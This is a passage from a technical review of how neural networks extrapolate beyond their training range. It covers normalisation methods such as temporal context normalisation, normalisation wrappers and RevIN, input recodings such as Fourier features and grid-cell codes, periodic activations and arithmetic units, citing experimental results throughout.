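The sliding and misaligned windows tested whether the window has to match the problem. A window of five pictures, for example, includes the first picture of the next problem. That picture is then normalised with a different mean and standard deviation from the rest of its problem, which distorts the differences between them. But the networks using these windows reached only 68.2 and 55.3 per cent on the training region. They had not learned the task properly, so failure to extrapolate only partly explains their low scores elsewhere.

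On the scaling test, accuracy with temporal context normalisation was 98.8 per cent at Scale 1, 77.8 per cent at Scale 2 and 48.7 per cent at Scale 6. No other method exceeded 21.2 per cent at Scale 6. However, 48.7 per cent is only slightly better than a model would score by detecting just the direction of change, and the rerun by Wu and colleagues did worse.

### Why accuracy still falls

If each embedding number were exactly u·level + v, with u positive, normalisation would remove both u and v. The LSTM would then receive the same values in every region, and accuracy would stay at 99.1 per cent. Accuracy falls because the encoder comes before the normalisation and must embed squares that were not in the training data, which does not constrain the embedding to stay linear in level for those squares.

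For example, suppose an embedding number equals the level up to 38 and then stays at 38. Levels 36, 38, 37 and 39 produce 36, 38, 37 and 38, which normalise to −1.51, 0.90, −0.30 and 0.90. The step from A to B is now twice as large as the step from C to D, so the correct answer looks wrong.

Scaling demands more of the encoder than translation does. A problem in Region 6 covers only seven neighbouring levels, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over that range. At Scale 6, the pictures in one window can be 36 levels apart. This may be why accuracy was lower at Scale 6 than in Region 6, even though the scaled squares are closer to the training data on average.

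The batch normalisation result also suggests that the encoder contributes to the failure. If the embeddings changed linearly with the levels, statistics from a batch of Region 6 problems would restore them to their training range, but accuracy in that region was only 30.8 per cent. Temporal context normalisation seems to help partly by changing what the encoder learns. In Webb and colleagues' best network with this method, the embeddings' main direction of variation followed the levels almost linearly. In their best network without normalisation, it did not rise or fall consistently within the training region.

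Accuracy also depended on which quantity varied. In Region 6 it was 87.0 per cent for brightness, 77.0 for size, 56.5 for vertical position and 37.3 for horizontal position. Brightening a square moves its pixel values along a straight line, and a ReLU encoder's output eventually changes linearly along such a line, whereas moving a square lights up different pixels. Position may have been hard because the weights for places that the small training squares never reached were poorly trained. This is at least as likely as Webb and colleagues' suggestion that convolutional layers discard position, since their encoder ends in dense layers.

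### One window or two

The visual analogies of Hill and colleagues show how much the choice of window can matter. The solver infers a rule from a row of three pictures with familiar values and applies it to a second row with unfamiliar ones. If the rows have levels 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13, normalising all six pictures together gives −1.18, −0.99, −0.79 and 0.79, 0.99, 1.18. Normalising each row separately gives −1.22, 0, 1.22 for both.

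Webb and colleagues got 74.2 per cent with a window for each row and 67.6 per cent with a single window. Batch normalisation got 66.1 per cent, and the original model of Hill and colleagues got 62 per cent. These pictures usually contain several objects and irrelevant variation, so the method helps with more than single squares. However, the test values are closer to the training range than in the green-square benchmark.

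### Restoring location and scale

A network can permanently discard the size of the squares in multiple-choice analogies, but not if it has to draw the next square. Webb and colleagues tested the drawing task with sequences of 20 pictures in which a white square moves and changes size. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and redraws pictures, reduced each picture to 10 numbers. An LSTM then predicted the next picture's numbers in normalised form, and multiplying by σ and adding μ restored the original units before drawing.

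The LSTM was trained on squares 3 to 13 pixels wide and tested on squares 13 to 31 pixels wide. The mean squared error per pixel was 0.0056 with temporal context normalisation and 0.0095 with batch normalisation using statistics from the test batches. It was 0.0507 with batch normalisation using statistics from the training set, and 0.0675 without normalisation. An entirely black picture would have an error of about 0.12.

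This test was easier than the analogies in two ways. First, the autoencoder had presumably seen the larger squares, since Webb and colleagues single out the analogy tasks as the ones where no part of the system had met objects outside the training range. Second, if they applied their formula as written, the mean and standard deviation covered all 20 pictures, including those the LSTM had yet to predict. A steadily rising number then always becomes the same ramp from −1.65 to 1.65, and its final value can be calculated from μ and σ.

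Normalising, computing and then restoring the units produces an equivariant function. Let m(x) and s(x) be the mean and standard deviation of a list of numbers x, let N(x) = (x − m(x))/s(x), and let g be any function:

f(x) = s(x)·g(N(x)) + m(x).

Replace every number in x by a times that number plus b, with a > 0. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b, the standard deviation becomes a·s(x), and N(x) does not change. Therefore

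f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g(N(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

The factor a has to be positive because a negative one turns the normalised pattern upside down.

### Networks without bias terms

A ReLU network with no biases satisfies the scaling half of this condition, f(ax) = a·f(x) for positive a, even without normalisation. Multiplying a number by a positive a does not change its sign, so ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), and the factor a passes through every weighted sum and every ReLU to the output. A single bias breaks the rule. For example, doubling z from 2 to 4 triples ReLU(z − 1) from 1 to 3.

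Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues removed every additive constant from four kinds of denoising network in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They trained the networks on limited ranges of noise, such as standard deviations from 0 to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on stronger noise, such as a standard deviation of 90. The ordinary and bias-free networks did about equally well inside the training range. Outside it, the ordinary networks did much worse, while the bias-free networks kept working at more than ten times the training noise.

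For an image y, a ReLU network with biases computes A·y + c, where the matrix A and the constant c depend on which units are on. Mohan and colleagues found that c was small at the training noise levels and grew sharply beyond them. Removing the biases makes c zero. They conclude that biases prevent generalisation to new noise levels, but concede that this does not fully explain why the bias-free networks generalise so well.

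Part of the explanation may be that stronger noise resembles lower contrast. A clean image x with noise of 90 is

x + 90n = 9·(x/9 + 10n),

where n is noise with a standard deviation of 1. A bias-free network therefore treats it as nine times a dim, low-contrast image with noise of 10, and training photographs contain plenty of dim, low-contrast patches. Rescaling cannot turn one amount of blur into another, and in preliminary tests on unseen blur levels the bias-free networks did no better than ordinary ones.

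### A wrapper for any network

The translation part of the condition is harder to build into the layers than the scaling part, because ReLU does not preserve shifts. Adding 3 to an input of −1 raises the output by only 2, from 0 to 2. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that earlier designs replaced ReLUs for this reason and generalised better across noise levels. One replacement takes two numbers and returns the smaller and the larger, so adding b to both inputs adds b to both outputs. These designs also cannot use standard transformer components, including layer normalisation and the usual form of attention.

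Saied and Fleuret leave the layers alone and put the whole network g between a normalisation and its inverse:

f(y) = std(y)·g(ỹ) + mean(y), with ỹ = (y − mean(y))/std(y).

The mean and standard deviation cover all the pixels and colour channels of the image y. The derivation above shows that f is equivariant for any g. Saied and Fleuret also prove the converse, that the wrapper can express every equivariant function. Any image whose values are not all equal can be written as std(y)·ỹ + mean(y). If f is equivariant, using std(y) for a and mean(y) for b gives f(y) = std(y)·f(ỹ) + mean(y), which has the required form.

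A convolutional denoiser, DnCNN, and two transformers, SwinIR and Restormer, were trained at a single noise level and tested at others. The ordinary networks did poorly away from the training level, while those with a normalisation wrapper were much more stable. Wrapped DnCNN closely matched a network with specially designed equivariant layers, which took 1.6 times as long per training step. The wrapper added no measurable time on a graphics processor.

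These tests measure image quality in decibels, and a score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error. When trained and tested at a noise level of 10, DnCNN scored 34.92 decibels without the wrapper and 34.77 with it. At a noise level of 50, it scored 27.17 without the wrapper and 27.22 with it. On real camera noise, SwinIR's scores with and without the wrapper differed by at most 0.01 decibels. The wrapper makes little difference to image quality when the test data resembles the training data.

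The wrapped and ordinary versions of SwinIR differed most when Saied and Fleuret used them repeatedly to fill in images with 90 per cent of their pixels missing. Both versions had trained at a noise level of 10, but this procedure starts from noise about 25 times as strong. The wrapped network reached 23.87 decibels and the ordinary one 6.08, hardly more than the 5.92 of the incomplete images. The gap between the networks corresponds to a squared error about 60 times lower for the wrapped one.

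Training on more varied data is an alternative to normalisation. Saied and Fleuret trained one ordinary SwinIR on noise levels from 0 to 55, and another on images with random changes of brightness and contrast. Both did better than an ordinary network trained at one noise level, but neither was as stable as the wrapped network.

Normalising the input without restoring the original units in the output performed worse than no normalisation, even at the training noise level. Such a network gives the same output for a dark image and a brightened copy, so at least one of the outputs must be wrong.

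### Testing above and below the training noise

The wrapped networks handled noise above their training level better than noise below it. Equivariance alone does not predict this, because a noisier image is not a brightened or stretched copy of a cleaner one. Saied and Fleuret explain the difference by the share of a normalised image's variation that is noise. When noise of standard deviation σ is added to a clean patch with contrast c (the standard deviation of its pixels), this share is approximately σ²/(c² + σ²).

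| Patch | Noise of 10 | Noise of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat, c = 2 | 96% | 99.8% |
| Strongly textured, c = 60 | 3% | 41% |

Training with noise of 10 on patches between these two covers shares from 3 to 96 per cent, which include most of those that occur with noise of 50. Training with noise of 50 covers no shares below 41 per cent, so textured patches with noise of 10 fall outside the training range.

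Saied and Fleuret measured this overlap on their training patches. They took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of cases at the training noise level and counted how many cases at another level fell inside it. With training at 10 and testing at 50, 88 per cent of the test cases fell inside the range, compared with 19 per cent for the reverse. They also found that, at a given share of noise, a wrapped network's normalised error hardly depended on the noise level. The wrapper turns much of the apparent extrapolation into prediction among familiar cases, but only where the normalised cases overlap.

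### Reversible instance normalisation for time series

Forecasters have the same problem when a series grows. A network trained on last year's electricity use may never have seen this year's level. Taesung Kim and colleagues introduced reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, for this purpose in 2022. It normalises the look-back window, the stretch of past values that the network receives, and converts the forecast back to the original units:

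x̃ = α·(x − μ_x)/σ_x + β

ŷ = σ_x·(g(x̃) − β)/α + μ_x.

Here μ_x and σ_x are the mean and standard deviation of the look-back window, g is the forecasting network, and α and β are learned during training. Adding 100 to every past value adds 100 to the forecast, and doubling every past value doubles the forecast. With several variables, *FreDN* (2025) computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each one.

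In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) compared RevIN with standard normalisation, which uses a single mean and standard deviation from all the training data. They used the same transformer throughout and tested it on dates and users absent from training. The table gives mean squared errors for the shortest windows they tried, in units that differ between datasets.

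| Data | Standard | RevIN | RevIN, trained on normalised errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Artificial waves with a trend | 1,500 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

The artificial series are the closest to a pure translation, because each is a sine wave on a steadily rising or falling line. RevIN reduced the error on them more than 300-fold, but it raised the error on the traffic data by 12 to 19 per cent, depending on the window lengths. The traffic series already differed little between dates and users, and Berthelier and colleagues found that normalising each window made the training and test data less alike.

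They also found that α and β made practically no difference. Computing the training loss before converting back to the original units did help, especially on electricity, perhaps because users with large values no longer dominated the loss.

RevIN is vulnerable to outliers because it normalises with the mean and standard deviation, which are themselves sensitive to outliers. In the window 10, 12, 10, 12, the values 10 and 12 are 1.7 apart after normalisation. If the window also contains a faulty reading of 100, they are only 0.05 apart, and the mean that RevIN adds back to the forecast is 28.8 instead of 11. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial outlier in an electricity series. RevIN's forecast was far off, while a version with robust statistics stayed close to the true values.

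Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, cite an analysis in which RevIN raised the squared error by up to 683 per cent on data with many outliers. They also object that subtracting and dividing cannot change the shape of a distribution, so a lopsided window remains lopsided. Their method replaces the mean and standard deviation with the median and the median distance from it, then applies the function arcsinh, which turns 1 into 0.88 and 100 into 5.3. Two parameters control the curve's shape. Training these parameters along with the network's weights pushed them back to values that made the curve almost straight, so Zhang and Xiao choose them by a separate search.

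Across 90 combinations of network, dataset and forecast length, their method was significantly more accurate than RevIN. It differs from RevIN in its curve, its robust statistics and its extra search, so the curve may not account for all of the improvement. The method is still equivariant, because the median and median distance change under ax + b in the same way as the mean and standard deviation.

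### When absolute values matter

Normalisation gives a network the same input for two windows that differ only in level and scale, even if their futures differ. Suppose a tank fills by one litre a minute until it holds 10 litres. After 4, 5, 6 the next value is 7, but after 8, 9, 10 it is still 10. With RevIN, the network receives the same input for both windows, so if it correctly predicts 7 after 4, 5, 6, it must predict 11 after 8, 9, 10. Berthelier and colleagues use a similar example of a signal that reaches a ceiling.

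Giving the network the mean and standard deviation as extra inputs restores the information that normalisation removes. However, unfamiliar means and standard deviations are again inputs from outside the training region. Berthelier and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a way to reintroduce them that works for every architecture.

The simple regression tasks show how restrictive equivariance can be. If the input is a single number, its mean is the number itself and its standard deviation is zero, so the wrapped network always returns its input. It therefore solves the identity task without training but cannot learn x² or the sine. A bias-free ReLU network with one input is slightly more flexible, but it can only produce two straight lines that meet at the origin.

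Normalisation also requires choosing which values belong in one window. The four terms of an analogy are an obvious choice, but a continuous video or a long text has no such boundaries. Webb and colleagues suggest using natural breaks, such as the ends of sentences, or moments when prediction errors suddenly rise. For colour images, Saied and Fleuret point out that the choice of window determines which changes the network will ignore. Normalising all three colour channels together removes changes in overall brightness and contrast. Normalising each channel separately would also remove a colour tint, which helps if the tint comes from the lighting but not if it is the colour of the object.

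## Recoding inputs so that new values resemble old ones

A feature map, which is a fixed transformation of the input, can sometimes help a network whose only input is a single number. Normalisation can't, because it needs several values to compare. For example, Aguilar and colleagues trained an MLP to learn the sine on the interval [−π, π], and 7.85 lies outside that interval. If every x is first converted to the pair (sin x, cos x), then 7.85 and 1.57 both become approximately (1, 0), which is within the range of inputs used in training.

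A feature map can also help without making new inputs resemble old ones. If y = x², then log y = 2·log x, so a model that receives log x and predicts log y only has to learn a straight line. Inputs larger than those in training still have larger logarithms, but a model that continues the same line will get them right.

### Putting the sine on a circle

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle of radius 1. The point goes round the circle once as x rises from −π to π, and again as x rises from π to 3π. The test interval therefore produces no new pairs, and neither does any interval farther out.

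Aguilar and colleagues tried this code, a simple case of Fourier features, on their MLP and on two pretrained models, TabPFN and TimesFM. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a transformer for tables. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. TimesFM, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2024, forecasts time series in a similar way from past values and, optionally, a second series whose future values the user knows. Aguilar's team tested the first version of TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters. The table shows errors on [π, 3π], where always answering zero would give an error of 100 per cent.

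| Model | Raw input | Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Linear regression | – | 0.0% |

The first number in the pair is already the answer, so the models only had to copy it. In a harder second experiment, the target was sin(x)·cos(2x) and the features were sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The target equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no weighted sum of the four features contains sin 3x, so linear regression had an error of about 82 per cent on [2π, 4π]. An MLP, which can learn to multiply features, had an error of 2.5 per cent. Its flexibility was an advantage here because all the codes were familiar and it didn't have to extrapolate.

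TimesFM did fairly well even without the code, because it forecasts from the pattern of past values and the 128 it was given covered a full period. When the past values came from the sine's Taylor polynomial, its forecasts still followed the sine, with an error of 9.5 per cent against the sine and 99.8 per cent against the polynomial. Pretraining seems to have biased TimesFM toward repeating patterns, which suits the sine but not the polynomial.

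Recoding inputs so that new values resemble old ones is not enough if the training data are too sparse. Aguilar and colleagues coded each of six periodic inputs as a sine and a cosine, and trained an MLP on a target that depends on all six jointly. With 729 examples, R² was −0.79 outside the training region and −0.80 inside it, both worse than predicting the mean. With 15,625 examples, it was 0.991 in both regions. The recoding had removed the difference between inside and outside, and the poor fit with 729 examples was due to too little data.

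### Why a logarithm didn't rescue TabPFN

In the x² experiment, the training inputs run from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10. Taking natural logarithms changes these ranges to 0 to 0.69 and 0.69 to 2.30. The farthest test point is then 2.3 widths of the training interval past its edge instead of 8, but the test interval is still outside the training interval.

| Model | Error with raw values | Error with logarithms of x and y |
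|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | – | 3.2% |
| TimesFM | 77.7% | 28.3% |
| MLP | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| TabPFN | 80.3% | 85.4% |

Aguilar and colleagues explain TabPFN's result by saying that it clamps its predictions to the range of the training outputs, which is roughly right. The true values average about 41 on the test interval, so an error of 85.4 per cent implies that the predictions averaged at least 6. They must have risen a little above the largest noiseless training output of 4, but not nearly enough to match x². A logarithm can't prevent this, because it leaves the test inputs outside the training range and does not change what TabPFN does there.

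The MLP failed for a similar reason, since its tanh units saturate. A ReLU network would have suited the logarithm better because it continues in straight lines outside the training region, but the standard MLP in these experiments had only tanh units. The result is therefore stronger evidence about saturating networks than about neural networks in general.

### Planets far from their stars

The same pattern appeared in real data. Kepler's third law relates the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance a from the star and the star's mass M. In logarithms, the law is a straight-line relation:

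log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M + constant.

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets from the NASA Exoplanet Archive that orbit within 0.5 astronomical units (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) of their star. They tested the models on 481 planets that orbit between 0.5 and 20 astronomical units from their star.

| Model | Error with raw a and M | Error with log a and log M |
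|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.1% | 3.8% |
| SINDy | 165.2% | 2.1% |
| TabPFN | 70.3% | 27.6% |
| MLP | 79.0% | 60.9% |

Linear regression on the logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. But astronomers often use this same law to calculate a planet's distance from its orbital period, so many entries in the catalogue satisfy it by construction, and the result is not a real rediscovery of the law. The experiment is still a good demonstration of how much it matters how the inputs are coded when the data are irregularly spread.

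### A code borrowed from grid cells

Sines and cosines of the right period suit a target that repeats. An analogy between locations does not repeat, yet a repeating code can help there too. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, which become active at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. In *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code Supports Out of Distribution Generalization*, Mondal and colleagues imitate these cells to code pairs of integers. The output of one artificial grid cell at location A is

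max(0, cos z₀ + cos z₁ + cos z₂), where zᵢ = bᵢ·(F·A + offset).

The vectors b₀, b₁ and b₂ have length 1 and point in directions 60 degrees apart. Each cosine makes parallel stripes across the plane. The three sets of stripes add up to bumps in a triangular pattern, and taking the maximum with zero removes the valleys between them. F determines how finely the pattern repeats, and the offset shifts it.

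The code has nine frequencies with 100 offsets each, so it turns every location into 900 numbers. The lowest frequency, F = 2π × 0.0028, puts the stripes 1/0.0028 ≈ 357 units apart. Each further frequency is √2 times the previous one, giving spacings of about 253, 179, 126, 89, 63, 45, 32 and 22 units. The bumps are about 15 per cent farther apart than the stripes.

Training uses locations from 0 to 99 on each axis, a square that holds about 17 copies of the finest pattern but only 7 per cent of one copy of the coarsest. Almost any location therefore has nearly the same code at the finest frequency as some location in the training square, but at the coarsest frequency, most locations outside the square have codes that never occur in training.

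### Choosing a frequency with a determinant

A network that receives all 900 numbers can rely on the coarse frequencies, which work inside the training square and fail outside it. Mondal and colleagues therefore select a single frequency before they train the network on the task. To choose it, they compare the determinants of the frequencies' covariance matrices. Each matrix is computed from one frequency's 100 units over the training locations, and it records how much each unit varies and how closely it follows the others.

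For two units with variance 1 and covariance c, the determinant of their covariance matrix is 1 − c². It is 1 if the units are uncorrelated and 0.19 if c is 0.9. The determinant is large when units vary a lot without duplicating one another. Coarse units change slowly across the training square and tend to rise and fall together, so their determinants are small.

The calculation also gives every unit a gate w between 0 and 1. If V is the covariance matrix for one frequency, I the identity matrix and W the diagonal matrix of gates, training adjusts the gates to maximise

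log det(W(V − I) + I).

A gate of 0 removes the unit from the determinant by replacing its row with a row of the identity matrix. The network takes its input from the frequency with the largest result, which was always one of the three finest, with stripes 45, 32 or 22 units apart. The main advantage of this selection is that it requires no test data.

### Analogies, addition and multiplication

As in the green-square analogies, the network chooses D from seven options, but each term is now a location. For the translation test, Mondal and colleagues shifted every coordinate by 100, 200 and so on, up to 900. For the scaling test, they multiplied the coordinates by factors up to 9.

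With the selected frequency, both an LSTM and a transformer were nearly perfect in every test region and did far better than a network that applied temporal context normalisation to the same code. Without selection, the LSTM overfitted the training data and did worse on translation than with any of the other methods, and the transformer did poorly too. Two versions that maximised the determinant during task training but kept all nine frequencies scored only about 30 to 60 per cent on translation and 20 to 40 per cent on scaling.

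Mondal and colleagues suggest that the code handles scaling because enlarging a fine pattern produces a coarser one. This can't be the whole explanation, since the successful networks received only one frequency. A simpler explanation is that the code repeats. Multiplying all the locations by 9 makes the steps between them much longer, but the code discards whole repeats of the pattern, and the remainders are like those in training.

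Discarding whole repeats also makes the code ambiguous. At the finest frequency, about 1,700 places in a 1,000-by-1,000 space share nearly the same code. This rarely matters in a multiple-choice test, because a random wrong option is unlikely to have nearly the same code as the right one. Mondal and colleagues also trained a network to produce the code of D instead of choosing D from a list. Its error was also close to zero, but one could not determine from such a code which of the matching locations was meant.

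The networks also learned to add and multiply pairs of locations, coordinate by coordinate, and had to pick results larger than any in training. Addition was nearly perfect. On multiplication, the LSTM reached 65 per cent, while no comparison model exceeded 20 per cent.

A one-dimensional example suggests why multiplication is harder. If the code repeats every 22.3 units, the numbers 3 and 25 have similar codes, because 25 is 2.7 past a full repeat. Adding 10 gives 13 and 35, whose codes differ by the same 0.3. Multiplying by 10 gives 30 and 250, which are 7.7 and 4.7 past a full repeat, so the difference grows tenfold, to 3. In related measurements, Mondal and colleagues found that the distribution of codes differed between training and test about five times as much for multiplication as for addition, though both differences were small.

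### What the code already contains

One can object that these networks never really leave their training region. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a code already learned for the entire space of possible test points. The network that solves the task is trained on labels from only 1 per cent of the 1,000-by-1,000 space, but the code covers all of it from the start.

The grid code works because the same units respond in the training square and far away from it. A code with a separate unit for every location also covers the whole space in advance, but networks with such codes stayed near chance on translation in the comparison without selection or normalisation. A unit for a single distant location is never active during training, so the weights attached to it aren't trained.

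The stronger part of the objection is that the formula needs exact integer coordinates, which the experimenters supply here. The green-square results suggest that an encoder trained on a small region would have trouble recovering these coordinates from pictures outside that region. Mondal and colleagues call combining their method with codes learned from natural data a critical next step. Their result is good evidence that a network can reuse a relation far from its training data once it has a suitable code, but obtaining that code remains a problem.

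### Periodic activations and arithmetic units

A designer can also build the required nonlinearity into the network instead of recoding the input. The best-known designs of this kind date from 2018 to 2020. In *Neural networks fail to learn periodic functions and how to fix it* (2020), Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proposed the activation function x + sin²(ax)/a, which adds a regular wave to a rising line. A unit with this activation keeps oscillating however large its input gets, unlike a ReLU or tanh unit.

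Xu and colleagues tested MLPs with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function, but each kind had limits. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target only if the training range was wide enough. Quadratic networks extrapolated a quadratic target with two layers of weights but failed with four, where three successive squarings can produce x⁸. Cosine networks were hard to train when they had many inputs.

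Trask and colleagues aimed at arithmetic in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. The failure of ordinary networks on their identity-function test was the motivation for a new kind of layer. Each weight in it is the product of a tanh and a sigmoid, which draws the weight towards −1, 0 or 1. A weight of exactly 1 continues the identity function forever, while a weight of 0.97 gives an error that grows with the input. For multiplication, a second part of the unit adds logarithms and takes the exponential of the sum:

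exp(w₁·log|x₁| + w₂·log|x₂|).

With both weights at 1, this equals |x₁·x₂|. The formula loses the signs, so −3 and 2 give 6. It is also very sensitive near zero, where a change from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the logarithm as much as a change from 100 to 1,000. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) replaces the formula with separate units for addition and multiplication that need no logarithms. The paper reports that training succeeded more consistently, but it still depended on careful starting values and penalties that push the weights towards whole numbers.

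### Letting the network find the period

A periodic unit is useful far from the training data only if it has the right period, and recent experiments suggest that training often fails to find that period. Aguilar and colleagues (2026) gave sequence models a task in which the correct label depends only on position and repeats every P positions. They trained the models on four periods and tested them on the next two. Random guessing would be wrong 99.6 per cent of the time.

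When the researchers supplied the sine and cosine of the correct period, a transformer and two recurrent designs, Mamba and S4D, each had an average error of at most 0.2 per cent on new positions. The usual sinusoidal position code for transformers, which mixes many fixed frequencies, gave errors above 97 per cent in all three.

With four trainable frequencies and P = 128, the transformer's error on new positions averaged 32.9 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. These figures fit two perfect runs and one complete failure. For P = 64, the figures were 66.7 per cent and 47.1 points, consistent with one success and two failures. Error on the training positions averaged zero in both cases, so it could not be used to tell which networks had found the period.

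### Graph networks that take a minimum

Some useful nonlinearities are not periodic. A graph network works on points, called nodes, connected by edges. Each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, usually by adding up the outputs of an MLP. Xu and colleagues asked why such networks sometimes handle much larger graphs than those in training, even though MLPs extrapolate poorly.

Finding the shortest route is their clearest example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm updates the distance to a node u by

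d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge between them. Suppose one neighbour offers 3 + 4 = 7 and another offers 5 + 1 = 6. The answer is 6. If all lengths grow tenfold, the offers are 70 and 60, and the answer is 60. A graph network that takes a minimum over neighbours leaves only the addition to its MLP. Addition is linear, and a ReLU network can continue it correctly. If the graph network adds up its neighbours' outputs instead, the MLP must learn the comparison as well, and comparisons are nonlinear.

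In experiments, networks with a built-in minimum found shortest paths better than networks without one on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths. A built-in maximum similarly helped networks find the largest number of edges at any node. These changes made less difference inside the training range, where an MLP can approximate the nonlinear step itself. The training graphs also had to be varied. Networks trained to find the largest number of edges using only rings, in which every node has two edges, had high errors on other graphs.

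Xu and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by changing the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, they added a feature for each pair of bodies, the mass of one body times the displacement to it, divided by the cube of the distance. The MLP then only had to add up these terms. This input worked better than raw masses and positions on unseen masses and distances, but choosing the feature required knowing Newton's law of gravity.

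### Codes that are slightly or partly wrong

These methods therefore all require someone to know roughly what the right code is. A wrong code can do as badly as none, or much worse. When Aguilar and colleagues trained linear regression on x² but took the logarithm of y alone, the error inside the training interval was 3.2 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent for the correct code. Outside that interval, the error exceeded 9,999 per cent, because fitting a line to the logarithm of y makes the predictions grow exponentially.

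Small mistakes can do less harm. In another test, an MLP trained on one period of a target with two periodic inputs, then predicted the next period. The researchers varied the frequency of the sine and cosine features, where 1.00 is correct. Errors are root-mean-square values, and always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.369.

| Frequency of the code | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|
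| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| 1.25 | 0.206 | 0.575 |
| No code | 0.012 | 0.554 |

A code whose period is 10 per cent off still does better than no code, but one that is 25 per cent off does not. The test only goes one period past the training data, though, and the mismatch grows with distance. After 50 periods, a code that is 1 per cent off is out by half a period, so it gives a sine the wrong sign.

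Errors inside the training region show when the frequency is too high, but not when it is too low. At 1.10, the code completes a full circle before the training interval ends, so inputs near the two ends get the same code even though their correct outputs differ. At 0.90, every training input still has a unique code, so the network can fit the data well.

Coding only some of the inputs correctly can also be worse than coding none. With four periodic inputs whose effects multiply, the error outside the training region was 0.009 when all four had the right code, 0.353 when none did, and between 0.50 and 0.60 when one, two or three did. TabPFN also did worse on distant planets when it received the logarithm of the star's mass but the raw distance. Its error on them was 7,188 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent with no logarithms, while its error on nearby planets was 4.4 per cent in both cases.
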